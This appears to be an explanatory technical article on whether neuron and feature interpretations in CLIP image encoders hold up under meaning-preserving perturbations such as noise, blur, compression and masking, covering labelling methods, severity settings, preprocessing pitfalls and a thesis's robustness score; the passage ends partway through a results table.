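# Testing whether neuron interpretations in image-text models survive changes that leave meaning intact

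## What a neuron interpretation claims and how a perturbation tests it

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants are learned from examples. In a network that processes images, each neuron has a value for each picture, called its activation. Researchers have found neurons whose activation is high for pictures of one kind of thing, such as sailboats or fire, and low for nearly everything else. A neuron interpretation is the claim that the activation tracks that thing. People interpret neurons to learn how a network produces its outputs, and a network would be much easier to check if they knew what its parts tracked.

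*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats an explanation as an approximation of the function from input to activation. This makes the explanation testable, because a good one lets us predict which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not. A photograph of a sailboat still shows a sailboat after someone adds grain, trims its edges, or saves it in another file format, so if "sailboat" is the right description, the activation should stay high. For a photograph of a kitchen, the activation should stay low with or without the grain. Changes like these, which leave the concept present and recognisable or leave it absent, are non-semantic perturbations.

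### How CLIP puts images and texts in one space

The best-known neuron interpretations concern CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a family of models from OpenAI. CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (they used 32,768) and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. To classify a picture, one embeds phrases such as "a photo of a sailboat" and "a photo of a tractor"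 and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

In this procedure, the captions supervise only the final embedding, so whatever a neuron inside the encoder comes to represent is a by-product. Radford and colleagues altered the resized pictures only by taking a random square crop, so they did not deliberately train the model on most perturbations. The model surely saw some noise and compression, since web photographs contain both, but no term in the objective rewards it for giving a clean picture and its noisy copy the same embedding.

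### What counts as a neuron

Radford and colleagues built the image encoder in two designs, and "neuron" means something slightly different in each.

Five of their models are ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters across the image. In these models, a neuron is one channel, which is the output of a single filter. That output is a coarse grid of values called an activation map. The last convolutional block of the RN50x4 model has 2,560 channels, each with a 9 by 9 map, according to *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis that measured ten of these neurons. A picture therefore yields 81 numbers per neuron, but interpreting the neuron requires a single number per picture. Reducing the map to one number is called pooling. Bocini takes the largest value in the map, while other researchers take the mean.

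The choice between maximum and mean affects the result of a perturbation test. A small sailboat on the horizon may activate one position out of 81. The maximum keeps that value, while the mean divides it by 81. A speck of noise that activates one position in an empty sky therefore has its full effect on the maximum but barely changes the mean. CLIP itself uses attention pooling instead. As *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes it, the model averages all positions into a summary token, then uses that token to combine the individual positions with weights that depend on the image. The maximum or mean that a researcher records is thus a proxy for what the rest of the network receives.

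The other three models are Vision Transformers. They cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a vector (a token), and add one extra token that becomes the output. Their neurons are in blocks that process each token separately, so each neuron has one value per patch and one for the extra token (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*). Researchers again have to pool these values or choose among them.

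A neuron can represent more than one concept in both transformer and convolutional models. Gandelsman and colleagues found transformer neurons that are polysemantic, meaning they represent several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Bu and Gandelsman traced a "butterfly" neuron's contribution through the separate parts of the attention pooling in a convolutional CLIP and found that one path was most active for butterfly clothing.

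Polysemantic neurons are the main reason researchers use a different unit of interpretation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. An SAE is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives every entry a value, mostly zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the entries with nonzero values. Each entry is a feature, a direction in the layer's activation space. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained such dictionaries on transformer versions of CLIP, with 32 times as many features as the layer has dimensions and about 30 of them active per token. Oikarinen and colleagues count any scalar function of the input as a unit, so any test designed for a neuron also works for a feature.

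Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to fur. Heavy noise destroys fine texture before it destroys an outline, so adding noise can distinguish between these two explanations.

### How a neuron gets its label

In the oldest method, a researcher runs a large collection of images (the probing set) through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and names what the top ones have in common. Many researchers add feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image to maximise the activation. Looking only at the top images can leave the interpretation ambiguous. In a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit the active pictures, and only the inactive ones rule out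 "animal".

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with measurement. They assembled images with concept labels on their pixels, enlarged each neuron's activation map to the size of the image, and kept the regions where the activation fell in that neuron's top 0.5%. For each concept, they divided the area where these regions overlapped the concept's labeled pixels by the total area covered by either. A neuron counts as a detector when this ratio exceeds 0.04, a fairly low threshold, and if several concepts exceed it, the neuron takes the top-ranked label. An experiment in the same paper supports naming single neurons. When the researchers randomly rotated the axes of a 256-channel layer, which keeps all its information but mixes the channels, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

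*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes neurons without needing labelled pixels. It uses a CLIP model to score how well each word in a list, usually 20,000 common English words, matches each probing image, and records the mean of the neuron's activation map on the same images. The neuron's label is the word whose scores across the images best fit its activations, under a similarity function that gives most weight to the images the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen neurons and found the description a good match for 65.5% of them. The matching step returns a best word even for a neuron with no clear concept.

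MILAN describes a neuron with a phrase instead of choosing a word. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) represent each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. They trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of such image sets, and this model proposes phrases for each neuron. The method then favours a phrase that is likely for the neuron's marked regions and unlikely for neurons in general. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that these regions do not completely characterise what the neuron does in the network.

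With any of these methods, the label depends on the neuron, the probing set, and the person or system that does the naming. Perturbing the images can affect that person or system as easily as the neuron.

### Where the strong claims about CLIP come from

In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which reported a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP that responds to photographs of the costumed hero, comic-book drawings of him and even the written word "spider". For comparison, they showed a person detector from an older image network that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. They sampled 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic. They could not interpret the other 6%. OpenAI described the highest layers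 in its announcement as organising images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

The evidence for that claim is uneven. Goh and colleagues chose the labels by hand after looking at hundreds of stimuli that activate each neuron. These examples show that some drawings of Spider-Man activate the neuron, but not how often other drawings of him fail to. The team studied one neuron in more detail, labelling about 650 images from across the activation range of a "Donald Trump" neuron. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. The team worried that the term "concept neurons" would encourage overinterpretation, and preferred to compare the neurons to topics. They also reported finding no San Francisco neuron, even though CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San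 Francisco.

The background comparison was with recordings from the human brain. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips record individual cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. A screening session shows about 100 pictures, six times each, to find one that a cell responds to. In the first study of these cells, later sessions showed different pictures of the same person, and the person's written name. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts that the most famous cell fired in response to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures.

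In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures they showed. They call only 86 of these "concept cells", because only those also responded to the written name. A cell that meets this standard may still be misnamed. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt.

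### Response, discrimination and label

Perturbing an image can affect an interpretation in different ways. The neuron's response to the concept may shrink or grow, the neuron may become worse at separating the concept from other things (its discrimination), or the labelling method may produce a different label. Studies that report "robustness" do not always measure the same one of these changes.

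An invented example shows how each property can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a neuron has the label "sailboat" and its max-pooled activation is 4 on close-up sailboats, 2 on distant ones and 0 on everything else. Half of the sailboat pictures are close-ups. An automatic method names the neuron from the fifteen pictures that activate it most. The activation ratio is the mean activation on perturbed sailboat pictures divided by the mean on the clean ones. AUROC is the chance that a random sailboat picture activates the neuron more than a random picture of something else, with a tie counting as half.

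| Pictures | Close-up sailboats | Distant sailboats | Other pictures | Activation ratio | AUROC | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | sailboat |
| Added noise | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | sailboat |
| White frame | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | sailboat |
| Light compression | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yacht |

Noise cuts every activation to a fifth of its original value. The order of the pictures does not change, so the neuron still separates sailboats perfectly and the same fifteen pictures rank highest. A method like Network Dissection would not detect the change either, because it sets its threshold at a percentile of the neuron's own activations, and the threshold would shrink with them. But the later layers now get a much weaker signal from this neuron.

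The white frame has the opposite effect. Its corners look enough like sails to produce an activation of 2 somewhere in every picture. Sailboat pictures already reach 2 or more, so their maximum does not change and the activation ratio is 1. But a framed kitchen now gives the same value as a distant sailboat, which a test that perturbed only the sailboat pictures would have missed. The label does not change because the close-ups still have the fifteen highest activations.

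Light compression does not change the neuron, but it changes how well each word matches the pictures. "Sailboat" and "yacht" matched the clean pictures almost equally well, so a faint alteration was enough to change which word matched better. In this case the instability comes from the labelling method, not the neuron.

High selectivity on clean images settles none of this. Selectivity compares the neuron's activations on clean pictures of the concept with those on clean pictures of other things, so it uses only the first row of the table and is equally compatible with the other three. Bocini's ten neurons in RN50x4, which include one for sailboats and one for fire, all score between 0.999 and 1.000 on a selectivity scale where 0.5 means no separation. On a robustness scale where 1 means that perturbed and clean pictures give the same mean activation, the same neurons range from 0.040 (puppies)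 to 0.478 (Arabic script), with the sailboat neuron at 0.161. Half of that robustness score comes from adversarial images, whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted to attack the network, so the score does not isolate the effect of ordinary noise. It also measures only the change in response, so a sailboat neuron at 0.161 might still respond more strongly to every noisy sailboat than to any noisy kitchen.

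A perfect score on clean pictures can also come from the wrong cue. If the sailboat pictures all contain open water and the comparison pictures do not, a neuron that tracks water will score the same as one that tracks sailboats. If the comparison pictures contain no motorboats, the label "boat" will score as well as "sailboat". More clean pictures of the same kind will not expose either problem. A perturbation can expose the first if it damages the water and spares the boat. Exposing the second requires adding pictures of motorboats, since adding noise to the existing pictures cannot show whether the neuron responds to motorboats.

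## Choosing perturbations and checking that they preserve meaning

Whether a change to a picture preserves meaning depends on the concept in the label. Converting a photograph to greyscale removes "red" but not "dog". Shuffling square tiles of a photograph largely preserves a brick texture but breaks up a face. Cropping a harbour scene to its left half keeps or removes the sailboat, depending on where the boat was. A tester has to start from the label and look for changes that neither remove the concept from pictures that show it nor add it to pictures that don't.

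It is easy to overlook that a perturbation can add the very concept a neuron is labelled with. Some standard sets of perturbations include artificial snow and fog. If the label is "snow", artificial snow puts the concept into every comparison picture, so a neuron that then activates on a snowy kitchen is behaving as the interpretation predicts. Added grain causes the same problem for a neuron labelled "old photograph".

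*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It sorts the parts of each image into three groups: the robot's own arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and nuisances such as wall colour, reflections and unrelated objects. Because the sorting depends on the instruction, the same cup can be essential for one task and a nuisance for another.

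Other researchers assume that their perturbations preserve meaning. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) lists 20 corruptions designed to preserve "the underlying task semantics", including one that removes the image completely. A blank image is a useful baseline, but it contains none of the original's visual concepts.

### The main families

Most current lists of perturbations go back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and most imitate problems that real cameras have, such as Gaussian noise in low light and motion blur when the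 camera moves. The benchmark's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture from the "Gaussian noise" set also has slight compression damage.

Two papers from 2026 show current practice. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images under 49 kinds of change, 42 of them at low, middle and high severity. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter protocol with four families of change: noise, JPEG compression, masked patches and an unrelated icon in a corner. In the table below, settings listed in threes are the low, middle and high levels from *VLM-RobustBench*, and the patch grid and icon come from *RECAP*.

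| Family | Parameter and example settings | What it usually preserves | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | Outlines, layout, average colour | Fine textures such as fur; "grainy photograph" |
| Gaussian blur | Radius 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 pixels | Colour, large shapes | Written words, fine textures, "out of focus" |
| JPEG compression | Quality 80, 50, 20 (lower is worse) | Shapes, coarse colour | Smooth gradients, fine textures, "pixelated image" |
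| Resizing | Scale 0.75, 0.35, 0.15 | Layout, large shapes | Small objects, small print |
| Crops and shifts | Share of the picture kept; offset in pixels | Whatever stays in the frame | Whole scenes, position, objects near the edge |
| Masked patches | 10% or 30% of a 14 by 14 grid | The uncovered parts | Small objects; concepts that depend on one part |
| Shuffled tiles | Number of tiles per side | Texture, colour | Objects, faces, scenes, written words |
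| Borders and unrelated insertions | Border of 10, 30, 60 pixels; icon of 40 by 40 pixels | The original, where nothing covers it | "Picture frame", "screenshot", "logo" |
| Colour changes | Greyscale; hue shift of 10, 40, 90 degrees | Shape, light and dark | Colours, flags, ripe fruit |

An entry in the last column can still be useful as a control, because the activation should fall if a perturbation destroys the concept. Shuffling tiles complements the noise test for "dog" against "fur". It breaks up the dog but keeps the fur, so an activation that barely falls suggests that the neuron responds to fur. There is some reason to expect shape to matter in a fully trained CLIP, since *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture–shape bias* (2025) reports that CLIP relies more on texture early in training and shifts towards shape later.

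Masking patches also requires deciding what to fill them with and which ones to cover. A black square has hard edges and may itself activate a neuron. Kang and colleagues fill the patches with mean grey, and Zhang and colleagues use a blurred copy of the image, since filling a region with zeros gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. A 30% mask on a 14 by 14 grid hides 59 of the 196 patches at random. A distant sailboat that fits inside one patch disappears in 30% of such pictures, and one that fills two patches disappears in about 9%. The corner icon can also hide something that matters. Kang and colleagues state that it covers nothing relevant to the question, but they pick the corner at random, so this is guaranteed only when none of the four corners contains anything relevant.

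### Setting the severity

A description of added Gaussian noise is hard to interpret without the noise's standard deviation σ and the pixel scale. If black is 0 and white is 1, multiplying σ by 255 converts it to the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Engineers also express the noise level as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 × log₁₀(1/σ) decibels when σ is on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Standard deviation | Grey levels out of 255 | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
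|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 34 dB |
| 0.05 | 13 | 26 dB |
| 0.1 | 26 | 20 dB |
| 0.2 | 51 | 14 dB |
| 0.3 | 77 | 10 dB |

Two studies that both "add noise" differ fifteenfold in noise level if one uses 0.02 and the other 0.3. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, used levels from 0.01 to 0.05 and describe their images as visually unchanged even at 0.05. Kang and colleagues report that at 0.2 people clearly see the noise but can still identify the thing the question is about. A neuron can therefore pass at 0.02 and fail at 0.2 without the results contradicting each other.

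Different families of perturbation have no common unit of strength, and labels such as "low" and "high" don't make them comparable. Saxena and colleagues found that darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness, the highest setting, lowered accuracy on MMBench, a visual question-answering test, by 1.6 percentage points, while frosted-glass blur at its lowest setting lowered it by 8.1 points. Even within one family, a stronger setting did not reliably lower accuracy more. In 30% of the cases on MMBench, accuracy fell more at a weaker setting than at the next stronger one, and glass blur lowered accuracy most at its weakest setting. These results come from the answers of whole models, not the activations of single neurons, but they are reason enough to test several levels and not to assume what happens between them.

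It makes more sense to set the levels by what people can still recognise. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAION-C*, a new benchmark of distorted images. They tuned five intensities so that recognition was nearly perfect at the lowest and either people or a current vision model performed at chance at the highest. The full range is suitable for ranking models, but only the intensities at which people are still nearly perfect are useful for testing an interpretation. At higher intensities, a neuron's activation may fall simply because the sailboat is no longer recognisable.

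For each concept, a tester can run a small pilot with people, find the strongest setting at which they still recognise nearly everything, and add two or three weaker levels. The tester should keep results for each level separate. ImageNet-C sums errors over all five severities, which works for ranking classifiers, but Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves note that noise can be benign or destructive depending on its severity, and a sum mixes the two. Fixing the random seed for each picture, as Saxena and colleagues do, also helps because every model or neuron then gets the same noisy copy.

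### Where in the pipeline the change happens

Before an image reaches CLIP, preprocessing code shrinks it until the shorter side fits the network's input (288 pixels for RN50x4), crops it to the central square, and scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The code then normalises each colour channel by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.27. The same perturbation can be strong or almost absent depending on which of these steps follow it.

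Shrinking an image weakens its noise. If a photograph is 1,152 pixels on its shorter side, each pixel of the 288-pixel version averages roughly 16 original ones, and independent noise drops to about a quarter of its strength. A standard deviation of 0.2 in the file reaches the network as roughly 0.05. Kang and colleagues add noise before the model's preprocessing, so for any model that shrinks its inputs, the strength of the noise reaching the network would depend on the size of the photograph. Shrinking also affects compression, since the 8 by 8 pixel blocks that JPEG leaves behind become 2 by 2. It may undo enlargement entirely. Enlargement was the most damaging change in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark, lowering performance by up to 34 points, but CLIP would shrink an enlarged picture back to its usual size.

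The central crop can also remove a perturbation before the image reaches the network. A photograph in the common 3:2 format loses a third of its width, so a narrow frame added around the image loses its left and right sides. The crop may also remove an icon in a corner.

The same noise value changes the image less if it is added after normalisation. Noise of 0.02 is 5 grey levels when added to pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale, but added after normalisation it corresponds to only about 0.005 on that scale, or 1.4 grey levels. The term "normalized" is easy to misread here, because in both 2026 protocols the noise applies to "normalized" pixel values, which evidently means values on the 0 to 1 scale.

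Clipping the noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1 also lowers contrast. On a pure white sail, the noise can then only make pixels darker, so the average brightness falls by about 0.4σ, which is 2 grey levels at σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.3, white drops to 0.88 on average and pure black rises to 0.12, so the picture loses almost a quarter of its contrast. A neuron that weakens at this setting may be reacting to the low contrast rather than the grain.

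For noise, blur and compression, the cleanest order is to resize and crop first, perturb on the 0 to 1 scale, clip, and normalise last. The tester should also save a few images just before normalisation and look at them, which takes a minute and would reveal most of the problems above.

### What CLIP met in training

CLIP may be invariant to some of these changes because of how OpenAI trained it. The clearest case is moderate cropping, the only perturbation in the table that OpenAI deliberately trained CLIP to handle. Training used random square crops, so when a photograph came up again, it had the same caption but usually a different crop, and the objective rewarded the model for matching both crops to that caption.

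Images with noise, blur and compression defects got into web-scraped training sets by accident. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with the same defects. CLIP's own training set, which OpenAI has not released, very likely contains similar pictures. When ImageNet-C appeared in 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich could ask researchers not to train on its corruptions, but nobody can guarantee that with hundreds of millions of unfiltered pictures. Li and colleagues argue that CLIP's much better scores on the older benchmarks might reflect exposure to these distortions rather than an ability to cope with new ones. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture–shape bias* reports that CLIP became less sensitive to noise as training went on, which is consistent with this argument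 but does not prove it.

A neuron that stays highly active on grainy pictures of sailboats still passes the test, even if it does so because the model saw grainy pictures in training. But that exposure limits how far the result extends. If the training pictures included compressed images, a neuron's stability under compression is weak evidence that it would be stable under a distortion they did not include. A failure on a familiar defect is harder to excuse, because the defect was not new to the model.

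To avoid distortions that models may have seen in training, Li and colleagues designed six that they expected to be rare even on the web. One alternates bright and dark cells in a checkerboard, another rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines, and a third replaces each tile with a different photograph of similar colour. Despite their rarity, several are poor choices for neuron tests because they don't preserve meaning. For example, some of the replacement photographs may show boats, which would be a problem when testing a neuron labelled "boat". The checkerboard is safer because it adds no objects, though it would be a bad choice for a neuron labelled "chessboard".

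### Random changes and optimised ones

All the perturbations so far are chosen without reference to the network. A researcher can also search for the change that lowers a particular neuron's activation the most. The usual method moves each pixel in the direction given by the gradient, while keeping each pixel's change within a small limit. For classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, the average accuracy over a set of common corruptions, from adversarial robustness, the lowest accuracy under any small change within a fixed limit. For a neuron, the equivalent measures are its average activation on noisy pictures of sailboats and its lowest activation on any picture nearly identical to a given sailboat picture.

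A rough calculation shows how much more an optimised change can move the activation than random noise of the same size. Suppose that, for small changes to one picture, the activation behaves like a weighted sum of *d* pixel values with weights w₁ to w_d. Random noise of size σ raises some terms and lowers others, so the changes largely cancel and the sum typically moves by σ√(w₁² + … + w_d²). An optimiser that changes each value by σ can pick the signs that lower every term, which moves the sum by σ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). If the weights are all equally large, the optimised change moves the sum √*d* times as far as the noise does. RN50x4 takes 288 × 288 pixels with three colour values each, so *d* is 248,832 and the ratio is about 500. Real weights are uneven and real networks are not linear, so the actual ratio will be smaller, but the two kinds of change clearly do not belong on one severity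 scale.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the labels that Network Dissection assigned to neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Gaussian noise of 0.02 on all probing images changed about 6% of the labels. Optimised perturbations of at most 0.016 per pixel value changed 96% of them, though fewer than a tenth of the images were perturbed.

Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found the same contrast in CLIP. Human and AI-generated paintings form partly separate groups in CLIP's embeddings, and the separation survives greyscale, cropping and aggressive downsampling. Yet optimised changes of less than 0.05, almost invisible to people, moved the embeddings of four pictures by 0.21 to 0.47 along the main directions of that separation, in a space where every embedding has length 1. Robustness to random changes, even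 harsh ones, is therefore not evidence of robustness to worst-case changes.

For ordinary questions about interpretation, random changes are a better test than optimised ones. An optimised picture of a sailboat still shows a sailboat, so a low activation on it counts against the claim that the neuron tracks sailboats in every possible picture. But few people who label neurons mean to claim that much, and a test that nearly every neuron fails cannot distinguish good labels from bad ones. The worst case matters when somebody has a motive to cause it. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to skin colour, using pictures supplied by the developer of a biased model. Results from optimised changes should go in a separate column and never be averaged with results from random ones.

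### Checking that the concept survived

People are the most direct judges, but the question they are asked has to match the label. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 19 people viewed each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. One category was "boat", so a correct answer would not show that a sailboat was still recognisable as a sailboat. A random guess would also be right one time in 16. Bocini instead asked people to describe the main object, person or text in two nouns, and counted a perturbed picture only if they still recognised the concept. Free naming doesn't suggest an answer, but somebody has to decide whether "yacht" counts, and a small boat in a large harbour may not be the main object. For many labels, it would work better to ask "Is there a sailboat in this picture?", provided that about half the pictures have none. The answers for those comparison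 pictures would also show whether the perturbation had introduced the concept.

Discarding perturbed pictures that people can't recognise can bias the result unless their clean originals are discarded too. In Bocini's score, the perturbed average covers only the recognised pictures, while the clean average covers all of them. For example, if the invented sailboat neuron has activations of 4 on close-ups and 2 on equally many distant boats, and noise halves both but leaves only the close-ups recognisable, the perturbed average is 2 and the clean average is 3. The activation ratio is then 0.67, although every activation fell by half. Removing the distant boats from the clean average as well gives a ratio of 0.5.

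People may also fail to recognise a picture that still contains enough evidence for a network, since Li and colleagues found that the best models now match or outperform the best people on their distortions. Excluding such pictures makes the test easier than it could be, but it avoids penalising a neuron for failing where people do too.

For crops, masks and insertions, a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, can help check how much of the object remains. The tester applies the same change to the segmentation mask as to the image and computes the share of the object's pixels that is left. This is quick and catches cases such as a distant sailboat hidden behind a grey patch. It can't detect damage from noise or blur, which leave every pixel in place. It can also miss the loss of an important part, since a boat can keep 80% of its pixels but lose its sail.

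A second model can screen thousands of pictures, but it has its own weaknesses. Saxena and colleagues measured a drop of 12.9 points for the Gemma model and an average drop of 5.1 points for the Qwen family under heavy shot noise, a grain that imitates the randomness of light. A picture that one model rejects may be clear to another model or to a person, so the second model's rejections are best used to choose which pictures people should check.

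That second model must not be CLIP or a model built on CLIP's image encoder. Suppose a neuron stays active on 60 of 100 noisy pictures of sailboats, and CLIP, partly because of this neuron, still matches the same 60 to the word "sailboat". A tester who keeps only the pictures that CLIP recognises will discard the 40 failures and report a perfect score. Distances in CLIP's embedding space have the same flaw. Li and colleagues estimated how unusual their distortions were by comparing the statistics of image collections' features in a CLIP-trained encoder. ImageNet-C was at a distance of about 40 from web pictures, and their own benchmark was at about 70. But a small distance may mean that web pictures often contain such distortions, or only that the distortions barely affect CLIP's features.

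## Testing whether the neuron still responds to its concept

The most direct test of a neuron interpretation is to perturb pictures of the concept and measure how much activation remains. In a master's thesis, Bocini did this for ten neurons in CLIP RN50x4 and also asked people whether they could still see the concept, which makes the thesis the closest study so far to a full test. It comes from the Harvard laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper on the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

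### The neurons and the pictures

The ten neurons are all from the last convolutional block and are labelled Trump, Arabic alphabet, puppies, sailboat, fire, Australia, droplets, raised hand, mushroom and fashion model. Bocini took some of them from earlier research and found others by comparing activations on pictures of a concept and on control pictures. The ten were therefore highly selective before the study began, and the other 2,550 channels in the layer may not behave the same way. OpenAI's Microscope, an online catalogue that showed the top images and a synthetic image for each of this model's neurons, is no longer available, so Bocini built a replacement.

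For each concept, Bocini collected 30 photographs from the web, checked by hand that they showed the concept, and gathered control pictures of similar visual complexity that did not. Bocini then changed the pictures in three ways. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The second shuffled 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture into a mosaic. The third used an algorithm to make small changes optimised to attack the network.

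These settings are harsh. The lowest noise level is twice the highest that Srivastava and colleagues used in their test of labels. Mosaics are a questionable choice for objects such as sailboats, and the test's validity depends heavily on whether people could still recognise the result. Bocini documents the optimised changes poorly, naming the standard method, projected gradient descent, but not the largest change allowed per pixel or the quantity being optimised, which could be the neuron's activation or the model's final output. The thesis is also inconsistent about the ordinary changes. Its overview diagram lists mild blur, JPEG compression and small geometric shifts, while the methods section and the worked example have mosaics.

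### The check with people

Bocini recruited 110 English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Between 20 and 30 of them viewed each image for at least three seconds and typed two short answers. The overview diagram shows the open question about the main object, person or text, but an appendix gives a question that asked whether the image contained the concept, revealing the answer. The recorded answers, which include "water", "sunset" and "abstract patterns", fit the open question much better.

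The scoring rule for whether people recognised a perturbed picture was lenient. It accepted any answer that contained the label or was part of it, appeared in a list of synonyms, or had a similar enough spelling. For the sailboat neuron, "boat", "yacht", "vessel" and "sails" all counted. A picture could therefore count as a recognisable sailboat when people could see only that it was some kind of vessel. The spelling rule could also accept a word with an unrelated meaning, since it required a similarity above 0.7 and "wire" scores 0.75 against "fire".

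The rule can also be too strict. Someone who types "dog" for a picture of puppies gets credit only if the synonym list includes that word, and someone who sees a kangaroo has little reason to type "Australia". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Trump neuron responds to MAGA caps and political messages as well as to photographs and caricatures of Trump, but a person shown a cap would probably type "hat".

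People recognised 64% to 66% of the Trump pictures under each kind of change, whether heavy noise, a mosaic or an optimised change. Small optimised changes barely alter what people see, yet recognition was no higher for them than for heavy noise. About a third of the pictures therefore probably went unrecognised because of the pictures themselves or the rule for scoring names, rather than the damage. Each picture lost leaves fewer to average, so a poor scoring rule makes the robustness score less precise.

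### From activations to a robustness score

The score starts from three means: the neuron's mean activation on clean pictures of the concept, on recognised pictures with noise or mosaics (the benign changes), and on recognised pictures with optimised changes. Dividing the second and third means by the first gives two activation ratios, r_benign and r_optimised. A ratio can exceed 1, because a perturbation can raise the activation. Bocini therefore replaces each ratio r with the smaller of r and 1/r, so that halving and doubling the mean both give 0.5 and only an unchanged mean gives 1. The robustness score R is the average of the two results:

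R = ½ × [min(r_benign, 1/r_benign) + min(r_optimised, 1/r_optimised)]

The thesis illustrates this with three photographs of sailboats, all of which people still recognised after the change.

| Change | Clean activation | Perturbed activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.82 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Mosaic | 1.99 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Optimised | 3.49 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

If these were the only pictures, the clean mean would be 2.77 and the benign mean 0.63, which gives r_benign = 0.23. The optimised ratio would be 0.49 divided by 2.77, or 0.18. Neither ratio exceeds 1, so the score is their average, 0.20. The same calculation over all the recognised pictures gives the published score of 0.161, with a standard error of 0.032, so the three examples are fairly typical of the set, though they score slightly better.

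Averaging the activations before taking the ratio can hide large changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on clean pictures, 8 on noisy ones and 0 on mosaics. With equal numbers of noisy pictures and mosaics, the benign mean is still 4, so the benign half of the score is a perfect 1. This did not happen in the sailboat examples, where both changes lowered the activation. But the published scores combine all three noise levels and all three degrees of shuffling, so readers cannot tell from them how severe a change must be before a neuron's response starts to fall.

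### What the scores establish

Bocini reports two further measurements. The causal effect is how far deleting or doubling the neuron's activation moves the model's output embedding. The human score is the share of images that people recognised, from a set that mixes synthetic images with pictures of the concept that strongly activate the neuron. InterpScore is the unweighted average of selectivity, causal effect, robustness and human score.

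The table below orders the neurons by robustness. It leaves out selectivity, which is 0.999 for raised hand and 1.000 for the rest. The "benign limit" column, which is not in the thesis, is twice the robustness score. The benign half of the score cannot exceed this limit because the optimised half cannot be negative.

| Neuron | Robustness | Benign limit | Causal effect (rank) | Human score | InterpScore |
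|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic alphabet | 0.478 ± 0.027 | 0.96 | 0.207 (4) | 0.252 | 0.484 |
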